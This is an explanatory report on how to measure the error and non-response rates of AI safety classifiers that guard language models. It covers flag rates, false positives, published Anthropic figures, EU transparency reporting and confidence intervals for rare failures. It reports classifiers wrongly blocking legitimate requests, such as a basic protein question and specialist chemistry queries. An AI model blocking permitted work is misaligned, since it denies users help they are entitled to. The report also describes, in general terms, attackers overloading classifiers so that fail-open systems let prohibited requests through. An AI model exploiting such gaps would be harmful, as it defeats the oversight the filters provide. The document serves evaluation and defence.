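# Measuring how often AI classifiers err or fail to respond under attack

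## What an AI classifier decides and the ways it can fail

An AI classifier is a model that assigns an input to a class. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, run classifiers alongside them to decide whether a message, an image or an action may go through. Such a classifier usually has two classes, "allow" and "block". It can fail by giving the wrong verdict or by giving none before the surrounding system times out. How often each failure happens is hard to measure because both are rare in a good system, finding the right verdict for even one request takes a person's time, and some of the people who send requests want the classifier to fail.

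### From request to verdict

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes an application that sends every prompt, paired with the model's response, to a safety classifier. Other systems judge the prompt and the response separately. In this report, a "request" is whatever unit the classifier judges at one time, and "traffic" is the stream of requests.

A classifier typically gives each request a score, which is higher the more the request resembles the forbidden examples in the training data. The operator sets a threshold, and the system blocks any request that scores at or above it. Microsoft's filter for the models on its Azure cloud uses just four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high), and by default it blocks anything at medium or above, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. An operator can also set several thresholds for the same score. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range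 Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives the example of a system that blocks at the score that 0.1% of harmless inputs reach, raises an alert at the score that 1% reach, and escalates at the score that 10% reach. Lowering a threshold catches more prohibited requests but also blocks more legitimate ones, so an error rate applies only to a classifier at a particular threshold.

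Some systems chain classifiers together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to guard its Claude models. The first stage uses very little compute and scores every exchange from the language model's internal activations. When that score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger second classifier also scores the exchange, and a weighted sum of the two scores determines the verdict. Only the final verdict counts toward an error rate. A harmless exchange that the first stage flags and the second stage clears is not an error, though it uses some extra compute and adds a short delay.

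Systems handle blocks differently. Azure returns an error to the application if the prompt triggered the block. With Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, a block sends the request to a model with weaker biology skills (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) points out that the language model can also decline a request itself, and that the interface labels both events "refusal", with a separate category field to tell them apart. Once a conversation has moved to the weaker model, later turns may go straight there. An outside observer who counts refusals, or answers from the weaker model, will therefore tend to overestimate the number of blocks.

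### Right and wrong verdicts

A classifier's verdict is right or wrong only relative to a written policy. Requests that the system should block under the policy are prohibited, and all others are legitimate. The policy and the classifier often come from different organizations. In the setting of *Regime-Conditional Verification*, the company deploying the application writes the policy but uses an off-the-shelf classifier, which may allow an exchange that the policy prohibits.

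A classifier can err by blocking a legitimate request, which is a false positive, or by allowing a prohibited one, which is a false negative, or miss. A journalist at the newsletter Understanding AI encountered a false positive in June 2026, when asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to the weaker model, according to the newsletter's article *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

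The line between the two classes can be less obvious than it is in the protein question. Anthropic deliberately designed its biology classifier to block a margin of requests that are very probably benign. Blocking them is an error if the policy is to stop only harmful biology, and Anthropic does call these blocks false positives, but it is correct if the policy includes the margin. An evaluator therefore has to choose which policy to measure against before counting errors.

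### A table with three outcomes

A classifier's errors usually appear in a table with two rows for the true classes and two columns for the verdicts. This table has no place for requests that get no verdict, which occur in real systems. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without filtering, and an error message in the response is the only sign.

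Medicine faced the same problem earlier, with unreadable scans and lost samples. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) distinguishes missing results, where nothing was recorded, from uninterpretable ones, where the test ran but its output was invalid. The review found that most studies of diagnostic accuracy drop such cases or handle them with simple methods, and that this biases their accuracy figures. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends keeping indeterminate results and reporting them in a separate column. Classifier results can be handled the same way, with timeouts (missing results) and garbled outputs (uninterpretable results) both counted under "no verdict".

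Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests in a day, of which 1,000 are prohibited. The classifier returns no verdict for 2,000 requests, 1,500 legitimate and 500 prohibited. Among the rest, it blocks 500 legitimate requests and allows 50 prohibited ones.

| | Allow | Block | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 997,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 999,000 |
| Prohibited | 50 | 450 | 500 | 1,000 |
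| Total | 997,050 | 950 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |

Six rates come out of this table.

| Rate | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of a population that has the property of interest, here being prohibited | 1,000 / 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| False positive rate | Share of legitimate requests that the classifier blocks | 500 / 997,500 | 0.05% |
| Miss rate | Share of prohibited requests that the classifier allows | 50 / 500 | 10% |
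| Flag rate | Share of all requests that the classifier blocks, rightly or wrongly | 950 / 1,000,000 | 0.095% |
| Precision | Share of blocked requests that are in fact prohibited | 450 / 950 | 47% |
| Non-response rate | Share of requests for which the classifier returns no usable verdict within its time limit | 2,000 / 1,000,000 | 0.2% |

The false positive rate and the miss rate in this table exclude requests that got no verdict. This barely affects the false positive rate, which is still 0.05% when calculated over all 999,000 legitimate requests. But it doubles the miss rate, because the 50 missed requests are 10% of the 500 prohibited requests that the classifier judged and only 5% of the 1,000 that arrived.

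When prohibited requests are this scarce, a classifier that blocks nothing can have higher overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, than one that catches some of them. The classifier in the example makes 550 errors on 998,000 requests, so its accuracy is 99.945%. Allowing every request would produce only 500 errors, for an accuracy of 99.950%. The two kinds of error therefore need separate rates.

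Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the classifier's error rates. In the example, more than half of the blocks fall on legitimate users, although the classifier blocks only about one legitimate request in 2,000. Legitimate requests are so common that this tiny share of them outnumbers the prohibited requests the classifier catches. Precision can be much higher on a test set made up mostly of harmful texts. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) tested a small classifier on 600 harmless and 5,761 harmful texts. The classifier blocked 23 of the harmless texts (3.8%) and 4,078 of the harmful ones (71%), which gives a precision of 99.4%. At those rates, it would block about 38,000 legitimate requests and 354 prohibited ones in the example's traffic, and its precision would be under 1%.

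People also confuse the flag rate with the false positive rate, even at careful organisations. Cunningham and colleagues tested their system in a shadow deployment, which means running a classifier on live traffic and recording its verdicts without acting on them. They found a flag rate of 0.05% over December 2025, defining it as the proportion of queries refused. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the same 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would be a false positive rate. The two rates coincide only if nearly all of the flagged queries were harmless. In the running example, the flag rate is almost double the false positive rate. Where prohibited requests are rare, the mistake is at least a cautious one, because false blocks cannot outnumber blocks and the flag rate is therefore approximately an upper limit on the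 false positive rate.

A relative improvement is even harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that an update to its biology classifier had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. Readers can't work out from this figure what share of legitimate requests the classifier still blocks, because they don't know the starting level or how many of the eliminated switches were mistakes.

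### Why the rates need estimating

The example is artificial in that somebody knows which requests are prohibited. A real system's log contains only the bottom row of the table. The operator can see that the classifier allowed 997,050 requests, blocked 950 and gave no verdict on 2,000, and can calculate the flag rate and the non-response rate from those counts. All the other rates depend on true labels, and to get a true label someone has to read the request and apply the policy to it. At thirty seconds a request, the day's traffic would take one reader more than 8,000 hours.

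Existing test sets do not show how often classifiers block legitimate requests in live traffic. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examined classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They rarely blocked legitimate requests on one benchmark, but the main classifiers blocked most legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones. The rate in live traffic depends on how often users send each kind of request, and the paper states that its test groups do not estimate deployment rates.

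The remaining option is to label some of the traffic and use it to estimate the error rate for all of it. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that evaluating an AI system from limited data is a standard statistical problem, inference about a population mean. An error rate is such a mean because it is the average of scores that are 1 for each request the classifier got wrong and 0 for every other request.

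The population is all the requests that the rate is meant to describe, such as every request the service received that day. A random sample is a part of the population picked by chance, where each request has a known probability of being selected. An estimate is the value an analyst computes from the sample to stand in for the unknown true value.

One way an estimate can go wrong is bias, which is error that persists on average however many times the analyst repeats the sampling. Suppose reviewers label all 950 blocked requests but only a random 2% of the allowed ones, then pool the results. They will find 450 prohibited requests among the blocked ones and, on average, one among the allowed ones. They will estimate a miss rate of 0.2% when the true rate is 10%, and a false positive rate of about 2.4%, which is almost fifty times too high. Stahlmann and colleagues describe the same distortion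 in medicine, where doctors are more likely to follow up patients who test positive. This makes a test look better than it is at identifying sick patients and worse than it is at identifying healthy ones.

Variance is how much an estimate changes from one sample to the next. If we draw 1,000 of the allowed requests at random, about 95% of the time the sample will contain none of the 50 misses, and the estimated share of misses among allowed requests will be zero. Most of the other samples will contain exactly one miss, which makes the estimate twenty times too high. Any single result is therefore of little use, even though the method is unbiased.

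A confidence interval is a range computed by a method meant to contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, often 95%. Berlin tested a fraud detector and found that 13 of 139,315 legitimate card transactions scored above a certain threshold. The estimated false positive rate is 0.0093%, with a 95% interval from 0.0050% to 0.0160%. Even with a sample this large, the upper end is about three times the lower. The share of repeated samples in which the interval actually contains the true value, called coverage, can fall below the stated 95% when the method's assumptions do not hold.

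### Adversarial load

Adversarial load is traffic that includes requests sent to cause wrong verdicts or to exhaust the classifier. These aims match the two kinds of failure, and both have names in computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attackers' goals by the system property they try to violate. In slides on the subject, Vassilev defines an integrity violation as causing incorrect model output, and an availability breakdown as disrupting timely and reliable access to the model.

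An attack on verdicts raises the miss rate if it works, and can shift other rates even if it fails. If 1,000 prohibited requests are added to the example, and the classifier judges them all and blocks 90%, the same share as for the prohibited requests it already judges, precision rises from 47% to 73% and the flag rate nearly doubles, although the classifier is no better or worse than before. The false positive rate doesn't change, because it depends only on legitimate requests. Berlin therefore prefers to hold that rate steady, since harmless traffic is plentiful and changes slowly, while new attacks are hard to enumerate and label. The miss rate has no similarly stable basis, because attackers change what they send.

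An attacker can overload a classifier with requests that delay the ones behind them, so that some requests, whoever sent them, reach the time limit without a verdict. The denial-of-service rate is the share of legitimate requests that get no verdict while the system is under adversarial load. If the system was under such load on the day in the example, the rate was 1,500 out of 999,000, or 0.15%. Among prohibited requests, half got no verdict. Chance cannot produce a gap of that size, and an operator who saw it would have good reason to suspect that someone was sending requests designed to exceed the time limit. The consequences depend on whether the system fails open, letting a request through when there is no verdict, or fails closed, refusing it. If it fails open, ten times as many prohibited requests get through without a verdict as get through because the classifier wrongly allowed them.

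## Choosing what the rate is a rate of

A classifier's error rate is undefined until the analyst chooses what to divide the errors by, what to count (messages, conversations, users or days) and whose traffic to test on. For the same classifier, these choices can change the rate from a small fraction of a percent to more than half. Published figures often leave at least one of these choices unstated.

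### The denominator

The 500 wrongful blocks in the previous section's example are 0.05% of all requests and 0.05% of legitimate requests, but 53% of blocked requests. A typical user will rarely have a legitimate request blocked, but an employee who reviews the blocks will find that most are mistakes.

An operator who knows the flag rate can get from one view to the other by labelling some of the blocks. Leaving aside requests without a verdict,

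false positive rate = flag rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − prevalence).

In the example, this is 0.095% × 0.53 / 0.999, or 0.05%. The prevalence barely affects the result when it is this low. Precision is fairly easy to estimate because reviewers only have to read blocked requests. The miss rate is harder to estimate because the misses are scattered among 997,050 allowed requests.

Readers can make conversions like this only if the publisher gives the underlying counts. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) tried to recover both error rates from studies of intrusion detection, the task of spotting attacks in network traffic. Of the 15 articles whose methods were consulted, only five gave usable figures. One of those five gave a clear false positive rate (12 false alarms in 6,000 harmless cases) but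 accounted for only 3,985 of its 4,000 attacks, so its detection rate could be anywhere from 99.4% to 99.8%.

### The unit

Suppose a classifier has a false positive rate of 0.05% per message. If errors are independent, the chance that it blocks at least one of *n* legitimate messages is 1 − 0.9995<sup>*n*</sup>. At this rate, 2% of 40-message conversations include a wrongful block, and 39% of users who send 1,000 legitimate messages have at least one blocked. If those users send 40 messages a day for 25 days, they have a message wrongly blocked on 2% of their days.

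In practice, errors cluster, because someone whose work touches a sensitive topic will trigger the classifier repeatedly while most people never do. For a given rate per message, clustering lowers the share of users affected. If the classifier wrongly blocks either all of a user's messages or none of them, only 0.05% of users are affected. The share cannot exceed 50%, because users who send 1,000 messages each get half a wrongful block on average. The same rate per message could therefore mean that anywhere from 0.05% to 50% of these users are affected, so an operator has to count affected users to find the real share.

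The best unit depends on what a block does. If it withholds one answer, counting messages is sensible. If it moves the rest of the conversation to a weaker model, as can happen with Claude Fable 5, counting affected conversations comes closer to what users experience.

### Anthropic's production figures

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first generation of the Anthropic system discussed in the previous section. They trained classifiers to block information about chemical weapons and tested them on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers than without them, a difference of about 19 conversations, so the margin of error is wide. Cunningham and colleagues later reported a flag rate of 0.073% for a version of this older system, compared with the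 0.05% already mentioned for the newest one.

| Published figure | Divided by | Traffic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 points (rise in refusals) | All conversations | Random sample of Claude.ai | Sharma and colleagues |
| 3.4% (blocks added to the model's own refusals) | All chemistry queries | WildChat, a public set of real chatbot conversations | Sharma and colleagues |
| 1.50% (false positive rate) | Legitimate questions | MMLU chemistry questions | Sharma and colleagues |
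| 26.05% (false positive rate) | Legitimate questions | GPQA chemistry questions | Sharma and colleagues |
| 0.05% (flag rate) | All queries | Live traffic, December 2025 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| 0.073% (flag rate, older generation) | All queries | Live traffic | Cunningham and colleagues |

Only the two middle figures, 1.50% on MMLU and 26.05% on GPQA, are clearly false positive rates, because every exam question is legitimate. MMLU covers school and university subjects, while GPQA consists of graduate-level questions written by specialists. Sharma and colleagues suggest that hard chemistry may demand more understanding than the classifier has, and they found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. Exam questions only roughly represent a working chemist's requests, but the gap suggests that the average over everyday traffic is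 a poor guide to what specialists experience. If one request in a hundred resembled the GPQA questions, those requests would add 0.26 points to the overall rate without affecting other users.

The 0.38 points are an increase in the refusal rate over all conversations, although the paper also describes them as an increase in false positives. They exclude cases where the classifiers block a request that the language model would have refused by itself. In the WildChat test, the model refused 3.6% of 1,000 chemistry queries and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. A user would see 7% of queries refused, but the classifiers' own flag rate could be anywhere from 3.4% to 7%, depending on how many of the model's refusals they would have flagged.

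The rate also depends on the policy. The same paper reports a rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic for classifiers built by the same method under a different policy, and about 44% for an early prototype that the team had tuned only for robustness.

Cunningham and colleagues call their rate of 0.05% substantially lower than the earlier 0.38%, but their rate is per query and the earlier one is per conversation. If each query has a 0.05% chance of being blocked and errors are independent, a conversation of seven or eight queries has about a 0.38% chance of containing a block. The difference in unit could therefore account for the whole gap if the earlier team counted a conversation as refused whenever any of its queries was refused.

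Other differences put the new system at a disadvantage in this comparison. Its policy covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, which should produce more flags, and its rate includes blocks on requests that the model would have refused anyway. The traffic also came from a different year and model. There may well have been a large improvement, but the two rates aren't enough to determine its size.

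The 0.073% is a much better baseline, because it counts queries under a policy with the same broad scope. Against that baseline, the flag rate fell by about a third. The comparison is still imperfect, since the older system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the new one guards Sonnet 4.5, and the paper's main text gives dates only for the new system's measurement. The same table lists two intermediate designs with lower flag rates than the final one, 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final design needs less compute and resists attacks better.

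The table also shows that a rate measured on one kind of traffic can be a poor guide to the rate on another. The researchers had tuned the older system and the first intermediate design to refuse the same share of WildChat, 0.1%. In production, the older system refused almost twice as many queries as the intermediate one.

None of the production figures gives the false positive rate directly. Anthropic could supply it by publishing the precision of a labelled sample of flags. For example, if half of the queries counted in the 0.05% were prohibited, the false positive rate was about 0.025%.

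Measuring performance on hostile traffic requires another rate, the share of attacks that succeed. On a test set of attack prompts, Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers cut this share from 86% to under 5%. An attack succeeded only if the model gave a harmful answer with enough detail, so an exchange could get past the classifier and still count as a failed attack. The success rate can therefore be lower than the miss rate, and both depend on which attacks the researchers put in the set.

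### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires large social media platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must also break the indicators down by official language. The template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) first applied to these platforms in the second half of 2025. It requires the accuracy, precision and recall of each moderation system, where recall is the share of prohibited content that the system catches. Platforms must explain each indicator and justify choosing it, but the instructions don't prescribe a formula or sampling method, or require a false positive rate.

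The instructions are to report the three indicators "for automatically removed content". Read literally, this makes accuracy the same as precision, since both are the share of removals that were correct. Recall can't be calculated from removed items alone, because it also depends on the content that the system missed, which is still on the platform. In the running example, accuracy is 99.945% over all verdicts and 47% over blocked requests. A platform could make a case for publishing either, so two platforms with identical classifiers could both follow the template and publish very different figures.

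If the precision is accurate, a reader can estimate the number of mistaken removals by multiplying the number of automated removals by one minus the precision. To calculate a false positive rate, the reader would also need the amount of legitimate content on the platform, which the template has no field for.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the first reports in the new format from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. Platforms must also send a record of each moderation action to a public database, and these eight sent 630 million records in the half-year. Some gave different information in their reports than in the database. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported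 heavy use of fully automated moderation but described the actions in their database records as not fully automated. When a platform classifies the same decision differently in the two places, no one can tell which decisions its automated error rate covers. Outsiders also can't check the rate by labeling a sample of the records, because the records contain only metadata and do not identify the content.

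### What overturned appeals can show

The same reports also show how often platforms reverse moderation decisions after users complain to them. This reversal rate looks like an error rate and is easier to find. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates that, in the second half of 2025, the largest platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome, or 39.1%. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to a "self-graded error rate". *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports the European Commission's own total, which is that platforms have reversed about 30% of 165 million contested decisions since the law took effect.

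These percentages are shares of contested decisions. How far they differ from the share of all decisions that were wrong depends on who appeals. Suppose that in the running example users appeal 10% of the 500 wrongful blocks and 2% of the 450 correct ones, and that reviewers decide every appeal correctly. Reviewers then overturn 50 of 59 appealed blocks, or 85%. If users instead appeal 30% of the correct blocks, reviewers overturn 50 of 185, or 27%. In both cases, 53% of all the classifier's blocks were wrong.

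The spread among platforms may partly reflect this effect. Maynard found reversal rates of 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the clothing marketplace SHEIN. YouTube also imposed 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints. Many unfounded complaints would lower its reversal rate however accurate its moderation was. Sellers on SHEIN may complain only when they have a strong case. These explanations are guesses, but the reversal rates alone can't establish that the spread comes from differences in accuracy instead.

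Most moderation decisions are never appealed. The 45.3 million complaints come from every kind of very large platform, including marketplaces, yet they equal only 7% of the moderation actions that the eight social media platforms recorded over the same period. At least 93% of those actions therefore have no appeal outcome. The complaint figures also combine decisions by people with decisions by software, so even a perfectly representative set of complaints would not show a classifier's error rate on its own.

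A reversal is also only the platform's own judgment of its earlier decision. Users can take a dispute to an independent body, and Maynard found that 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes decided in the half-year went against the platform. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), from one such body, gives a lower figure of 59% for cases from April 2025 to March 2026 in which the Centre could review the content. For removed content it was 52%. The independent bodies may be correcting lenient self-review, or they may receive the strongest cases. There was only about one such dispute for every 3,000 complaints decided internally, so the disputes could differ greatly from the typical complaint.

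Appeals are least useful for measuring misses, where the classifier allows prohibited content. On a social network, a bystander can report a prohibited post and complain if the platform leaves it up. The European Commission template counts such complaints, but a post that nobody reports produces none. A private conversation with a chatbot may have no bystander, so the only person who knows that the classifier allowed a prohibited request is the one who sent it. Even a legitimate user whose request is blocked may reword it instead of complaining.

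Reversals still give a minimum number of mistakes, which is 17.7 million if the platforms were right to reverse all of those decisions. The reversed decisions can also help developers find topics on which a classifier fails, but their frequency is not the frequency of errors.

### A rate to promise users

An operator who wants to give customers a guarantee needs a rate that doesn't change when attackers change their behaviour. In July 2026, Cisco, which sells security software and employs Berlin, argued for using the false positive rate. Vendors retrain detectors often, and a customer who accepted one false alarm per 1,000 legitimate requests should not get one per 200 after an update. Vendors can hold this rate steady without modelling attackers, which matters because a training set contains only past attacks.

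Berlin ties each score to a fixed false positive rate. After each retraining, he runs the new detector on a large set of harmless inputs, finds the raw score that 0.1% of them reach, and relabels it 0.5. The raw score that 0.01% reach becomes 0.7, and so on. A customer who blocks at 0.5 can therefore keep that setting after every update. In his credit card test, the false positive rate on fresh data differed from its target by at most 2.3% of that target, for targets from 10% down to 0.1%.

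The method works as promised only if the calibration set is harmless. An operator who used unlabelled traffic instead would be setting the flag rate rather than the false positive rate, and attackers could then shift the false positive rate by sending more requests. Cisco's post begins with a customer whose setting flags about one in 1,000 "requests" and only later defines the rate over harmless traffic.

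The promise also has to specify which traffic it covers. Berlin acknowledges that a change in legitimate users' behaviour changes the actual rate at every threshold. The chemistry results show that a customer with many chemists could see a far higher rate than the one measured on average traffic. The promise also covers only one detector at a time. A customer who runs ten detectors, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, could lose anywhere from 0.1% to 1% of legitimate requests, depending on how much the detectors' mistakes overlap. Cisco therefore advises measuring combined policies separately.

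The most serious objection is that an operator can keep this promise while catching almost nothing. A program that blocks a random 0.1% of requests has a false positive rate of 0.1%, which stays the same through every update, but it misses 99.9% of prohibited requests. Less extreme trades happen in practice. In one comparison that Fernández-Barrios and colleagues reconstructed, replacing one intrusion detector with another cut the false positive rate from 6.9% to 3.3%, while the detection rate fell from 94.0% to 93.7%. On that test set, this meant 328 fewer false alarms and 31 more missed attacks. A customer who saw only the false positive rate could not judge whether the trade was worthwhile.

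Berlin accepts the point and tests detection separately. He holds the false positive rate fixed and compares how many attacks each candidate model catches, so that a model can't look better just by blocking more. His fraud detector caught 83% of fraudulent transactions at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Unlike the false positive rate, that 83% describes only the attacks in the test set, and an operator can't promise customers that next month's attackers will resemble them.

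## Confidence intervals when failures are few

An analyst labels a random sample of *n* requests and finds *k* failures. The estimated failure rate is p̂ = *k*/*n*, and the true rate is *p*. For a false positive rate, *n* counts only legitimate requests, and for a miss rate, only prohibited ones. If each request fails independently with the same probability *p*, then *k* follows a binomial distribution. Errors in real traffic tend to cluster by user, so intervals that assume independence are usually too narrow.

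### Four intervals for one count

*Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) compares four common ways to compute an interval from *k* and *n*. In the formulas below, *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Interval | Limits |
|---|---|
| Wald | p̂ ± *z*√(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n*) |
| Wilson | (p̂ + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) |
| Agresti-Coull | p̃ ± *z*√(p̃(1 − p̃)/ñ), where ñ = *n* + *z*² and p̃ = (*k* + *z*²/2)/ñ |
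| Clopper-Pearson | Lower: the *p* at which *k* or more failures have a 2.5% chance. Upper: the *p* at which *k* or fewer failures have a 2.5% chance. |

The Wald interval, the standard textbook method, assumes that p̂ varies around *p* in a bell curve and estimates the width of that curve from p̂ itself. Wilson's interval also relies on the bell curve, but it calculates the width separately for each candidate value of *p* and keeps the candidates within 1.96 standard errors of p̂. Agresti-Coull adds about two imaginary failures and two imaginary non-failures, then applies the Wald formula. Clopper-Pearson uses the binomial probabilities directly, which is why statisticians call it exact. Its lower limit is zero when there are no failures, and statistical software computes the other limits from the beta distribution.

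With 3,000 requests, the four methods give these 95% intervals (negative limits appear as zero):

| Failures | Wald | Wilson | Agresti-Coull | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.128% | 0 to 0.154% | 0 to 0.123% |
| 1 | 0 to 0.099% | 0.006% to 0.189% | 0 to 0.209% | 0.001% to 0.186% |
| 5 | 0.021% to 0.313% | 0.071% to 0.390% | 0.059% to 0.402% | 0.054% to 0.389% |

The Wald interval fails in the first row. When p̂ is zero, the estimated width of the bell curve is also zero, so the interval contains only zero, as if the classifier could never fail. A classifier with a true failure rate of 0.05% would have no failures in 3,000 requests 22% of the time, and each time the Wald interval would exclude the true rate. With one or five failures, the interval has some width, but its upper end is still much too low.

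Coverage can be calculated without any simulation. For a given *n* and *p*, McGrath and Burke add up the binomial probabilities of every *k* whose interval contains *p*. When failures are rare, the answer depends almost entirely on the expected number of failures, *np*. The same calculation for three values of *np* gives:

| Expected failures | Wald | Wilson | Agresti-Coull | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
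| 1 | 63% | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| 5 | 87% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| 20 | 95% | 94% | 94% | 96% |

A common rule of thumb allows the Wald interval once the expected number of failures, *np*, reaches five, but its coverage at that point is still only 87%. An analyst also can't check the rule directly, because *np* depends on the unknown failure rate. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, point out that using the observed count instead is circular, since the count estimates *np* well only if the sample is already large enough.

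### No failures at all

A sample without failures still puts a limit on the failure rate. The chance that *n* independent requests all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest rate that remains reasonably compatible with such a sample is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* is approximately 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. If none of 3,000 requests fails, the analyst can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

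The Clopper-Pearson limit for the same sample is 0.123%, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 changes the logarithm to −3.689 and the limit to about 3.7/*n*. Both limits are correct, but the rule of three suits an analyst who decided beforehand to report only an upper limit. An analyst who normally reports two-sided intervals, but switches to the rule of three after finding no failures, can miss the true rate more than 5% of the time. If the true rate is 3 in *n*, for example, this analyst's intervals miss it in about 6% of samples.

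The rule gives much looser bounds on miss rates, because prohibited requests are scarce. A classifier that catches all 100 prohibited requests in a test set may still have a miss rate of 3%. Labelling more ordinary traffic barely helps. In the running example, only 500 of the million requests the classifier judges are prohibited, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain one or two.

### Nineteen refusals in 5,000 conversations

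Anthropic's announcement of its first-generation classifiers reports the 0.38-point rise in refusals discussed in the previous section, or 19 more refusals in 5,000 conversations. If 19 were a count of failures, the Wald interval would run from 0.21% to 0.55% and the Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.23% to 0.59%. The Wald interval is symmetrical, while the Clopper-Pearson interval extends further above 0.38% than below it, as it should for a rate this close to zero. With 19 failures, though, the choice of method no longer makes much difference.

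Both intervals exclude zero by a wide margin, yet Anthropic describes the increase as not statistically significant. This is because 19 is the difference between two refusal counts, and the uncertainty of a difference depends on more than its size.

Suppose the unguarded model refuses 150 of the 5,000 conversations, and the guarded model refuses the same 150 plus 19 others. An analyst who treats the two sets of results as independent samples adds their variances and gets an interval of −0.31 to 1.07 percentage points for the difference in refusal rates. Nearly all of the width comes from the 150 shared refusals. But when both models handle the same conversations, a shared refusal does not affect the difference, so it should not add to the uncertainty.

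A paired analysis removes it by counting only the conversations on which the systems disagree. If *b* conversations end in a refusal only with the classifiers, and *c* only without them, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

In the example, *b* is 19 and *c* is 0, and the interval shrinks to between 0.21 and 0.55 points. There is also an exact test that doesn't assume a bell curve. If the classifiers made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, so the chance of all 19 going the same way would be about one in 260,000.

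A paired analysis can still be inconclusive. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so if the researchers generate a fresh answer for each system, some refusals will disappear by chance when the classifiers are switched on. If 119 refusals appeared and 100 disappeared, the difference would still be 19 conversations, but the interval would run from −0.20 to 0.96 points. Anthropic's description of the increase would then be right even under a paired analysis. The announcement attributes its error bars to the normal approximation for a single proportion (the Wald method), which suggests that each refusal rate got its own interval. It does not give *b* and *c*, the two counts a reader would need to do the paired analysis.

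### Anglin's simulations

Psychology researchers who use language models to classify texts face the same problem with small counts, and many ignore it. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, searched informally for peer-reviewed psychology articles that reported performance figures for such models and found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

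Anglin then tested how well different confidence intervals work for figures such as precision and recall (one minus the miss rate). The simulations drew samples of 10 to 250 independent texts from populations in which the true value was between 50% and 95%. For each combination of sample size and true value, Anglin measured how often the 95% interval contained the true value.

The Wald interval did worst among the formulas. At a true value of 95%, its coverage was 66% with 20 texts and 40% with 10. Coverage with 10 texts is so low because a classifier that is right 95% of the time makes no errors in 60% of samples, and the Wald interval then has zero width and misses the true value.

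The percentile bootstrap, a popular alternative, failed almost identically, with coverage of 66% and 38%. It repeatedly draws new samples from the original one, with replacement, recalculates the error rate for each and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. If the original sample contains no errors, neither do the new ones, so the interval again has zero width.

The other three formulas performed well. Clopper-Pearson coverage was essentially always at least 95%, as the theory requires. Agresti-Coull coverage never fell below 92.5%. Wilson coverage was usually within 2.5 points of the target, and its lowest value was 89%, with 11 texts and a true value of 95%. Anglin recommends Agresti-Coull as the default because it is simple, but considers the other two reasonable.

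These results, from error rates of 5% and more, also apply fairly well to a classifier that blocks one legitimate request in 2,000, because coverage for rare failures depends on the expected number of failures. At a true value of 95%, the expected number of errors per sample ranged from 0.5 to 12.5. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, samples of 1,000 to 25,000 legitimate requests would have the same range of expected wrongful blocks.

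None of the four formulas applies to F1, a popular summary figure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

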